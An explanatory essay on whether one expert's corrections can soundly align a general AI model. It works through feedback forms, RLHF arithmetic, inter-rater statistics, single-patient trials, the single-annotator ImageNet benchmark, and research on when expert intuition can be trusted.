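# Can one expert's corrections be a sound basis for aligning a general model?

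## What a correction is, and the argument for relying on one expert

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. For the large language models behind today's chatbots, much of that effort is correction. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then ask people to judge its answers and use those judgments to change how it responds. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually draws on many paid annotators, but a developer can also take all the judgments from one specialist. It is harder to tell whether that is sound for a general model, which many people use for many kinds of tasks, most of them outside the specialist's field.

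A correction is any feedback that a model's output was wrong or could be better, and the overseer is the person whose corrections the model learns from or follows. Suppose that in the spring of 2025 a developer hires a physician to correct a general chatbot's answers to medication questions. A man just home from hospital after a heart attack writes that a scan showed his heart pumping normally, and asks whether he needs the beta-blocker he was prescribed, a drug that slows the heart. The chatbot answers that the drug probably adds little in his case and that he could reasonably leave it out. The physician, who has put such patients on beta-blockers for twenty years, disagrees.

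### Four ways to correct an answer

She can edit the answer to tell him to take the drug and raise any doubts with his cardiologist. An edit marks the fault and supplies a replacement. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note that one edit can serve as three kinds of training data: the new text is an example to imitate, the pair of texts shows that the new one is better, and the amount of changed text measures how bad the old one was. Each of these can mislead. If she fixes the worst sentence but leaves a mediocre paragraph, the new text is better than the old but still a poor example to imitate. The amount of changed text is a bad measure in medicine, because turning 25 milligrams into 250 adds one digit, while a friendlier greeting can change thirty words. Misra and colleagues also assume that edits will be decent because the people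 making them need the result for themselves, but a physician editing answers for strangers has less at stake.

The edit also doesn't show her reason. She may think the drug saves lives, or she may only object to a chatbot telling a patient to skip a prescription. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset of human feedback and edits, each editor wrote a summary of the changes. Even so, some editors ignored the feedback they were given and made the changes they thought were needed instead.

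A score, such as 3 out of 10, shows how bad an answer is without needing a second answer for comparison. It doesn't show where the fault is or offer anything better, and it depends on how the expert uses the scale. It can also depend on things nobody asked her to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes, based on earlier work, that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with the user.

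The chatbot can also produce two answers and let her choose. Developers like this form because they assume people find comparing easier than scoring, according to Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. A choice shows which answer she prefers and little else. Both answers may be bad, and if the chosen one is longer, more cautious and mentions a cardiologist, any of those features could have decided it. To reduce this ambiguity, *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that shows the chooser, after each choice, plain statements of what the model would infer from it, which she can confirm or change.

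Or she can state a rule, such as never telling a patient to skip a heart drug without asking the prescriber. The rule also applies to questions she has never seen. In simulations by Metz and colleagues, descriptive feedback about whole classes of behaviour generally produced the best agents, but it came from a program that knew the true reward, which no physician does. A rule also leaves out its exceptions and how it ranks against other rules. The overseer may not know her own rules well, either. People revise their criteria as they look at more outputs, which Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, call "criteria drift". An expert's stated criteria can also fail to match her scoring, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tests whether giving a model those criteria helps.

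### Three routes from a correction to a changed model

The quickest way to apply a correction is to add it to the text the model reads before answering, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer can put the expert's rule, or her edited answer as an example, in the instructions that precede every question. Alternatively, the developer can store it in a memory from which the system retrieves entries that resemble the new question. The change takes effect at once, and deleting the text undoes it. A talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) uses the name "Oracle" for an expert who works this way, inspecting outputs and often editing the prompt herself.

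Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer pairs the patient's question with the physician's edited answer. The model assigns a probability to each token of that answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the question and the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 and a token with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. An algorithm changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with her next edited answer. These changes are typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in the original training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

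Every token of the answer counts equally in that average, so the one sentence that matters to the patient may carry only a fiftieth of the weight. *HelpSteer3* reports a related problem, in which a model trained to edit text often returned it unchanged. The paper suggests that copying may have been an easy way to get a low loss, since human edits keep most of the original words. Fine-tuning also doesn't naturally limit changes to medication questions, because the model uses the same weights to answer every question.

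The longest route runs through a second model. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number, and its training consists of making those numbers reproduce the overseer's choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer A has reward *a* and answer B has reward *b*, the probability that she picks A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

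Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer "take it" and 0.4 to the answer "leave it out". Since e^1.2 is 3.32 and e^0.4 is 1.49, the predicted chance that she picks the first is 3.32 / 4.81, or 69 percent. If she picks it, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If she picks the other, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17 and the weights change more. Over many choices, the rewards move apart where she chooses consistently and stay close where she doesn't. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69 percent, so a high reward does not by itself mean a good answer.

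The same formula works for edits, with the edited text treated as preferred to the original. For scores, Metz and colleagues fit the reward directly, by minimising the squared difference between the reward and the score. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on the pairs without a reward model.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the reward and β sets how hard the training pushes. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the reward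 gap of 0.8 makes "take it" 2.2 times as likely as "leave it out". If β is 5, "take it" becomes 55 times as likely and appears in 98 percent of the replies, although the reward model put the preference for it at 69 percent.

Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. With one annotator, the only noise left is her own inconsistency. If she makes the same mistake every time, the reward model is trained on it as signal.

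### Three meanings of "sound"

Suppose the training works, and the chatbot now tells such patients to take their beta-blockers because the drug will protect them. This answer could be sound in three senses. It could be faithful to the expert, meaning that she would give the same answer. It could be one that other competent physicians would accept. Or it could be right by outcomes, meaning that patients who follow it do better.

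In the spring of 2025, the first two plainly held. Beta-blockers had long been "a foundational treatment" after a heart attack, according to the cardiologist Borja Ibáñez, quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research at ESC Congress* (2025). He added that the evidence came from trials that predated modern care.

Newer evidence came that year from *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025), which pooled five trials that randomly assigned patients like the man in the example to take the drug or not. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1 percent of those on the drug died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, against 8.3 percent of those without it, according to the Goodfellow Unit's *Beta-blockers not effective after MI when ejection fraction is preserved*. The hazard ratio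 was 0.97, with a 95 percent interval from 0.87 to 1.07, so a modest benefit or a slight harm remains possible. Her correction was faithful and respectable, but it moved the chatbot away from the better answer on the drug's benefit. The trials don't affect the other half of her edit, that he should talk to his cardiologist before dropping a prescription. The opposite rule, that the drug doesn't help, would not be safe either, because the European Society of Cardiology (2025) reports that there may still be a benefit for patients whose hearts pump slightly below normal.

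In an older case, an accepted treatment killed patients. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, and that physicians often prescribed drugs to suppress them. In a trial of two such drugs, 56 of 730 patients taking them died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the results "especially surprising". A chatbot that had learned from a conscientious cardiologist a few years earlier might well have recommended the drugs, and her colleagues would not have objected.

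### Measuring agreement: kappa and ICC

Trials like these take years and thousands of patients, and most of what an expert corrects will never be tested in one. Researchers therefore often measure whether experts agree with each other, mostly using two statistics. To illustrate both, suppose the physician and a colleague score six chatbot answers from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher is a pass.

| Answer | Physician's score | Colleague's score | Physician's verdict | Colleague's verdict |
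|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | pass | pass |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | pass | fail |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | fail | fail |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | fail | fail |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | fail | fail |

Kappa applies to the verdicts. They match on five answers of six, or 0.83, but some matches would occur by luck. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the usual correction by imagining that each rater tosses a coin weighted to his or her own pass rate. The physician passes half the answers and the colleague a third, so their coins would agree with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

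kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart tracings, which is 85 percent agreement but a kappa of 0.69.

For the scores, we can use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) define in *Intraclass correlation* as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest is between answers, and it is 5.6. The variance between the two raters is 2.0, and there is no residual variance because the colleague is exactly two points stricter every time. The ICC is therefore 5.6 / 7.6, or 0.74. A second version, the consistency ICC, ignores constant differences between raters and is 1. Liljequist and colleagues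 advise reporting both when raters differ systematically. These two physicians would never have disagreed if they had chosen between pairs of answers instead.

Researchers use words to label ranges of these scores. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses a common scale that labels a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", while noting that the scale's bands are arbitrary. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* rates an ICC below 0.5 as poor and one from 0.75 to 0.9 as good. A known weakness of kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same verdict, because chance agreement is then already very high. On one item in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, raters agreed 97 percent of the time and kappa was 0.027. Safety checks on a chatbot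 whose answers are mostly harmless will tend to have the same problem.

Both statistics can also measure occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments from one time to another, if she judges the same cases twice. Neither measures outcomes, so two cardiologists answering the beta-blocker question in 2024 could easily have reached a kappa of 1 whether or not their answer was right.

### Why a developer would want only one expert

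Husain and Shankar, who teach engineers to test AI products, recommend that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" over quality. This is appealing partly because one expert costs less and is easier to find than several. In the current version of their guide, *AI Evals*, they call for 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples for each kind of failure that an automated judge is to catch. Having three physicians label every example would triple the labelling cost, and the developer might not be able to find three. Relying on one expert is also faster, because the team doesn't have to settle disagreements between experts before making changes.

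Another argument for relying on one expert is coherence, since one physician's trade-offs between caution and usefulness at least reflect a single person's judgment. Halpern and colleagues show that, with many annotators, an idealised Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by how often a randomly drawn annotator would prefer each one to a randomly drawn rival answer. That favours answers with broad, middling support, and critics of such rules have long complained that they reward blandness.

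Husain and Shankar offer their advice as opinion from practice, with no experiment comparing one expert against several. They also make it conditional on scope, writing that a product may be too broad if a team feels it needs five experts to judge a single interaction. A medication assistant can be narrow enough, but a general model has about the broadest scope a product can have. Their case for one physician therefore doesn't obviously carry over to a chatbot that also answers questions about tax and grief.

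### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on her corrections in a general model needs something like the following.

1. The corrections reflect skill more than idiosyncrasy. Skill is the part of her judgment that tracks something beyond her, such as outcomes or a defensible professional norm. Idiosyncrasy is the stable part that is peculiar to her and tracks nothing else.
2. Where competent experts differ, there is good reason to follow this one.
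3. Training recovers her standard, meaning the rule or set of priorities by which she judges, and not her slips.
4. The result satisfies other competent experts.
5. It holds on tasks nobody corrected.

Some uses need much less than the full argument. If the physician only wants drafts of replies to her own patients, in her own manner, she needs little more than premise 3, because she wants faithfulness and can catch the errors herself. Premises 2 and 4 are needed when strangers rely on the model, and premise 5 when they ask it about anything they like.

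The premises can also conflict. Her advice on beta-blockers followed a defensible norm, so it counts as skill under premise 1 even though later trials contradicted it. A colleague who doubted the drug in 2024 would have been closer to what the trials found but would have failed premise 4. Premise 2 doesn't require her to be the most accurate physician available. The reason to follow her might be that she is responsible for the product or that its users share her priorities, and these reasons would justify following her on different questions.

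Premise 5 requires the most of a general model. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found reward models that did well on held-out examples from their own dataset but much worse on another dataset that was also about helpfulness. Moving between those datasets is a much smaller change than moving from heart drugs to tax.

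## What data from a single person can and cannot show

If the physician in the beta-blocker example corrected five thousand answers instead of fifty, the developer would know her standard much better, but the corrections would still be n-of-1 data, meaning they come from one person. Whether that matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. Medicine has long dealt with the same problem, because a doctor may need to know whether a drug works in one patient, while an insurer needs to know whether it works in most.

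### Trials with one patient

In an n-of-1 trial, a single patient alternates between a drug and a placebo over several periods, in random order, without knowing which is which. Since the same person takes both, differences in age, genes or severity can't explain the result. Random order and repetition make it unlikely that the illness just happened to ease whenever the patient was on the drug. *Combined N-of-1 trials to investigate mexiletine in non-dystrophic myotonia* (Stunnenberg, Woertman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the design suits stable, chronic conditions and drugs that wear off quickly. It hardly works for surgery or acute illness, where the patient can't return to the starting point.

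Their own trials tested mexiletine for a rare inherited disease in which muscles relax too slowly after use and become stiff. Neurologists had long considered it the best drug for the disease, based on clinical experience, but in 2006 the Dutch health insurance board stopped paying for it because there were no adequate trials. The team therefore gave each patient one to four "treatment sets" of 11 weeks: four weeks on the drug or placebo, a week off, four weeks on the other, and two weeks to analyse the data. In the last two weeks of each four-week period, the patient phoned in a daily stiffness score from 1 to 9. After each set, the team checked whether the evidence for or against a benefit was strong enough to stop.

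*Effect of Mexiletine on Muscle Stiffness in Patients With Nondystrophic Myotonia* (2018) reports a set of single-patient trials that 27 of 30 enrolled patients finished. The team found a clinically meaningful effect, which it had defined as a difference of more than 0.75 points, in 24 of the 27. To generalise from these trials to other patients, the team used a hierarchical model, which treats each patient's effect as one draw from a population of effects and estimates the individual effects and the population average together. Average stiffness was 2.50 on mexiletine and 5.56 on placebo, a difference of 3.06 points with a 95 percent interval from 1.96 to 4.15. A conventional analysis of the same data gave a difference of 3.12, close to the 2.69 from an earlier ordinary randomised trial. Stunnenberg (2019), in *Effect of mexiletine on muscle stiffness in nondystrophic myotonia*, estimates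 that the single-patient design needs 11 patients, compared with 57 for the ordinary trial.

If the team had studied only one patient, and he was one of the 24, his trial would have shown that the drug worked for him, but not whether it works for nearly everyone with the disease or for one patient in five. If he was one of the other three, his trial could have been right about him but badly misleading about everyone else. Extending the trial from four sets to forty would not have made it less misleading about them.

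Single-patient trials can also correct what people conclude from their own experience. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, recruited 200 people who had stopped taking statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Each was assigned six two-month periods, three on a statin and three on placebo. Among the 151 who reported symptoms under both, the average score on a ten-point scale was 0.11 points lower on the statin, with a 95 percent interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher. These people had blamed the statin because they felt pain while taking it, and on average they were wrong. The physician's twenty years of prescribing beta-blockers are also uncontrolled experience. The average doesn't show that every patient was wrong, though. Of 113 patients who received their own results at the end, 17 had scored at least one point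 worse on the statin. With only three periods of each treatment, chance could account for some of them, but perhaps not all.

A developer can run the same sort of trial on an expert. Suppose the developer suspects that the physician marks down any answer that doesn't mention a cardiologist. The developer takes forty answers, writes each one with and without the mention, and has her score all eighty in random order, with the two versions of each answer weeks apart so that she has forgotten the first. If the versions without the mention consistently score lower, she has the habit. The result doesn't show whether other physicians have it.

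The physician's data also don't show whether the habit is a good one. The analogy with patients doesn't apply here, because patients in the mexiletine trials reported their own stiffness, while the physician is reporting on answers that will affect other people.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

To see what more data from her can fix, suppose that every chatbot answer has a true value on her ten-point scale, such as the score it would deserve if all its consequences were known. Her score is then

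score = true value + level + pattern + occasion noise

Level is her general leniency or strictness, which is the same for every answer. The colleague in the kappa example, who was two points stricter every time, differed from her only in level. Pattern is her stable reaction to a particular answer beyond that general leniency or strictness, such as an extra point for an answer that keeps a patient on his medication. Occasion noise is the change in her score when she scores the same answer again.

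Let these three errors be independent, average zero across experts, and have variances of 0.5 for level, 1.0 for pattern and 0.5 for occasion noise. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. A single score has an expected squared error of 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.0. If she scores the same answer *k* times and the developer takes the average, her level and pattern are in every one of the scores, so only the occasion noise shrinks:

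error with one expert asked *k* times = 1.5 + 0.5/*k*

If *m* different experts each score the answer once, all three errors shrink together:

error with *m* experts asked once each = 2.0/*m*

| Scores averaged | All from one expert | Each from a different expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 0.02 |

Two experts asked once each have an error of 1.0, which is lower than the single expert can reach however many times she is asked. The right-hand column understates the error if experts share any, because it assumes they share none. If all of them were wrong by one point in the same direction, every entry in the table would rise by 1.0, and a hundred experts would be little more accurate than five. Experts were in roughly this situation with beta-blockers in 2024.

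No statistical method can recover the true value from her scores alone. Suppose she scores the "take it" answer five times and gives it 8, 8, 7, 9 and 8. The spread of those scores estimates her occasion noise. Their average of 8 could mean that the answer deserves an 8 and she has no bias, or that it deserves a 5 and she adds one point to every answer and two more to advice to take a drug. Both explanations predict the same scores. Having her score more answers doesn't help, because each new answer adds two unknowns, its true value and her pattern on that answer. With *n* answers, the developer has *n* averages and 2*n* + 1 unknowns, including her general leniency.

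Having a second expert score the same answers shows some of what one expert's scores can't. The two experts differ in level if the gap between their scores is constant, and in pattern if the gap varies from answer to answer by more than their occasion noise can explain. The comparison doesn't show which expert is closer to the truth. To determine that, the developer needs outcomes or an independent argument for one standard over the other.

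One expert's judgment is more accurate when the developer only wants an overall grade for the chatbot. Averaging her grades over 100 different answers would largely cancel pattern and occasion noise. The squared error of the overall grade would be 0.5 + 1.5/100, or about 0.52, nearly all of it from her level. But this assumes that her pattern noise is unrelated from one answer to the next. A physician who favours keeping patients on their medication favours it whenever she grades an answer about medication, and averaging over more of those answers doesn't remove the preference.

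### What choosing between two answers removes

The developer can get rid of level by asking for choices instead of scores. Say that "leave it out" deserves a 6 and "take it" deserves a 5. The physician is one point lenient, and her pattern adds a point to "take it" and subtracts one from "leave it out". She would score them 7 and 6, so she picks "take it". A colleague with the same pattern who is two points stricter would score them 5 and 4 and make the same choice. Subtracting one score from the other shows why:

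difference in scores = difference in true values + difference in pattern + difference in occasion noise

The expert's level cancels when we compare her scores for two answers, but her pattern remains, and in this example it reversed the choice. If her patterns for the two answers are independent and have the variances above, the gap between her scores has an error variance of 2 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.0. Asking her an unlimited number of times would reduce that to 2.0, while asking a second expert once and averaging the two experts' scores would reduce it to 1.5.

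A reward model trained on one expert's choices can't learn how lenient she is, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. With enough consistent choices, though, it will learn her particular preferences. Collecting choices instead of ratings therefore addresses differences in how people use rating scales, but not the harder problem of differences in what they prefer.

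### Asking the same person again

The value of repetition depends on how large the stable errors are compared with the noise. The best measurement of this is in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), which analysed 1.2 million guesses from three annual competitions at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors estimated the number of small objects in a giant transparent champagne glass for a prize of €100,000, and the correct numbers ranged from 12,564 to 23,363. Many people guessed more than once.

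Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy only slightly. Averaging ten guesses from one person was about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.6 to 2.0 people. Extrapolating to unlimited guesses gave an equivalent of 1.6 to 2.1 people. Part of that gain came from players improving as they went along. With this learning removed, the equivalent fell to about 1.5 people, which implies that the variance of people's stable errors was about twice that of their random noise. In the invented example above, the ratio is three to one, so averaging unlimited answers from one expert would be as accurate as averaging single answers from 1.33 experts.

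Averaging two guesses from the same person helps more when the guesses are further apart in time. When players entered both guesses at the same time, the correlation between them was above 0.8 and the gain from averaging was 16–18 percent. When several weeks had passed, the correlation fell to about 0.5 and the gain rose to about 30 percent. Van Dolder and van den Assem interpret this with some caution because the players chose their own timing. They estimate that even with unlimited time between guesses, one person's guesses would be worth no more than those of two people. A developer who wants a second opinion from the same physician should still wait a few weeks before asking, although her standard may drift over longer periods.

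Guessing the contents of a glass isn't expert work, and there was only one glass a year, so nobody could separate a player's level from his pattern. The paper's term "idiosyncratic bias" covers both. For expert work, van Dolder and van den Assem expect repeated estimates from one person to do worse, because the players all saw the same glass, whereas people in most real settings also differ in what they know. But they see a use for repeated estimates when only one person can make an informed estimate, as under extreme specialisation. A developer who needs corrections on a disease that only three doctors in the country treat may have no better option.

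The competitions also show that adding more people does not guarantee an accurate estimate. In 2015 the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86 percent too high and was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses.

### When a few people are enough

Some sciences have relied on data from one or two people for over a century, with good results. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) gives the strongest defence of the practice, drawing mostly on psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and Gustav Fechner did most of the work on his law of sensation the same way. Both laws are still in the textbooks. Smith and Little admit that picking out successes proves little, since failures tend to be forgotten. But vision scientists still publish experiments on two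 or three observers, often members of their own laboratory, and their field seems to have avoided the replication failures found in social psychology.

They explain that each observer is a complete experiment. Thousands of judgments from one observer give a precise estimate of how that person's performance changes with, say, contrast. An experiment on three observers is then one experiment and two replications, and if all three show the same curve, the result is hard to dismiss. More people would add little if each contributed only a handful of noisy judgments.

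Averaging over people can also produce a result that is true of nobody. If learners each jump suddenly from ignorance to mastery, but at different times, their average shows gradual improvement. Effects in opposite directions can similarly cancel out. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) simulated 50 participants from a population whose average effect was exactly zero, and with 500 trials each, 32 of them showed a statistically significant effect of their own. If half of all physicians like long answers and half dislike them, a reward model trained on their pooled choices may be indifferent to length, even though none of them is. Learning from one expert at a time avoids this problem, but a developer could also avoid it with several experts by keeping their data separate.

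The defence depends on conditions that vision laboratories meet and most correction work doesn't. Smith and Little quote the vision scientist John Ross, who explains that the field can use so few people because its measurements are precise and differences between observers tend to be small. Laboratories keep those differences small by using practised observers and adjusting the stimuli to each observer's threshold, which removes differences in level much as choices between answers do. The experimenter also knows the contrast of the stimulus without relying on the observer's report. A physician who scores medical advice has practice, but no instrument measures the true quality of the advice, and physicians often disagree about it. Thousands of her judgments are a good way to learn her standard, which is premise 3 of the argument for relying on one expert. They give much less support to premise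 1, that her standard reflects skill, or to premise 4, that other experts would accept the result.

### From one expert to a share of experts

One person's data does say something about other people, and the method of Ince and colleagues puts a number on it. A researcher tests each participant separately for some effect and counts the positive results. As *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* explains, the statistical test can be of any kind as long as the researcher controls its rate of false positives, α. If a share γ of the population would give a true positive, the chance that a randomly chosen person tests positive is

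θ = γ + (1 − γ)α

Take the trial on the physician's habit of marking down answers that don't mention a cardiologist. Suppose that it has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, that it never misses an expert who has the habit, and that beforehand every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She tests positive. The probability of that result is 0.05 + 0.95γ, so larger shares become more likely in proportion. Adding up the probability from 0 to some share *g* gives

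P(γ < *g*) = (0.05*g* + 0.475*g*²) / 0.525

Setting this to 0.05 gives *g* = 0.188, so the developer can be 95 percent sure that at least 19 percent of experts have her habit. That bound was 5 percent before anyone was tested, but the habit could still be shared by only a fifth of physicians or by all of them. The probability that a majority share it has risen from 50 to 73 percent.

The bound rises quickly with more experts. It is 0.34 if two out of two test positive and 0.53 if four out of four do. Four is the fewest experts that could make the developer 95 percent sure that most experts have the habit. The number of questions each expert answers doesn't appear in the formula. More questions make the test less likely to miss a real habit, but this example already assumes that it never does, so asking the single expert another ten thousand would leave the bound at 0.19. With a less sensitive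 test, the method estimates the share of experts who would test positive, and Ince and colleagues point out that the share who have the habit may be higher.

Even the 0.19 figure is valid only if the developer chose the physician at random from the experts it wants to generalise to. Companies don't hire that way, and the formula doesn't account for how she was chosen. If she got the job because she enjoys working with chatbots or trained at the same hospital as the founder, her result could be typical of physicians like her and of few others.

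### The single annotator behind ImageNet's "human error"

In a famous case from machine learning, one person's result became a figure for people in general. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 programs competed annually to sort photographs from it into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, wanted to know how well people would do at the same task.

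One annotator practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more, and had an error rate of 5.1 percent. Another practised on 100, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0 percent. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8 percent on the first annotator's images and 5.8 percent on the second's. Whether people were still ahead of machines in 2014 therefore depended on the annotator, although the difference in practice must explain some of the gap between the two.

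The paper concluded only that a trained annotator "is capable of outperforming the best model". One person is enough to establish that, just as one patient is enough to establish that a drug can work. The paper's significance test (p = 0.022) accounts for chance in the choice of images but not in the choice of annotator, which no test could account for with only one annotator.

The two annotators also made different mistakes. Of the 204 images that both labelled, only the first annotator was wrong on 6, only the second was wrong on 19, and both were wrong on 5. Counting an image as correct if either annotator got it right would reduce the error to 2.4 percent. That figure is optimistic, since in practice someone would have to know which annotator to believe, but relabelling by the first annotator alone could not have revealed this possible improvement.

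Later writers gradually dropped the qualifications attached to the 5.1 percent figure. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a team used it as the benchmark when announcing what it believed was the first program to beat human performance on the challenge. The team explained that the figure came from one well-trained annotator, and warned that the result didn't mean machines saw better than people in general. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives about 5 percent as the error of "a trained human". The winning programs' error fell below that figure, to 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

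*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports a better comparison, made over a year with five trained labellers. The team first relabelled 40,000 images to allow for photographs that fit several categories. By their measure, only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people, and people were still ahead on the 590 object categories. The scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison with the 5.1 percent, and the best of five is a demanding standard. Still, with more people and better labels, the date at which machines overtook people moved by about five years.

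Those labels were a larger problem than the choice of annotator. After inspecting the mistakes of the first annotator and GoogLeNet, Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 0.3 percent of the labels were wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are separate from the test images used to score the two annotators. They found that about 12 percent of the labels were incorrect and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. Researchers still report ImageNet accuracy more often than any other measure of visual recognition.

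The new labels are also open to dispute. In *Hard or Mislabeled*, Guo (2026) compared them with an earlier relabelling and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 percent of images. Guo also looked at the images that 66 standard classifiers all got "wrong". Among those with a clear verdict, the label was wrong 61 percent of the time. The 5.1 percent therefore measures how often one person disagreed with the original labels, which were themselves human judgments, and some of those disagreements were due to labelling errors.

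## Telling skill from idiosyncrasy in an expert's judgment

ImageNet's organisers could check annotators against its labels, even though some of the labels were wrong. A developer has no such reference for most of the physician's corrections. When she prefers one answer about a heart drug to another, the preference may come from something she has learned about patients or from a personal habit that reflects no such knowledge, and the training data would look the same either way. Psychologists have tried to tell skill from habit by asking whether a person could have learned the skill at all, and by looking for signs of it in the judgments themselves.

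### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses who made good decisions very quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree about when to trust professional intuition but ended up mostly agreeing.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein follow Herbert Simon in treating intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. The answer is likely to be good only if two conditions hold. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

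Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and listed the cues they were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers, however experienced, fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

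Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. He had plenty of practice and what looked like excellent feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

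An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether her judgment reflects skill or idiosyncrasy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's figures showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who had answered separately and always took the more confident person's answer. This worked well when most people were right, but when most were wrong it did worse than the better member of the pair, because confidence tracked how common an answer was rather than how accurate. A physician who felt certain about beta-blockers in 2024 may have done so partly because her colleagues would have said the same.

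### Skilled at some tasks and not at others

Psychologists used to disagree about whether experts were any good. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the disagreement to the professions they studied. Decision researchers had mostly looked at behavioural fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive psychologists had mostly looked at static ones such as physics.

Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau's review found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group tended to have predictable outcomes, more experience of the task,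 good feedback and material that doesn't change while they examine it. A grain inspector can re-examine a sample or send it to a laboratory, but a judge who jails a defendant never finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, still look to features of the task to explain why some fields produce more skill than others.

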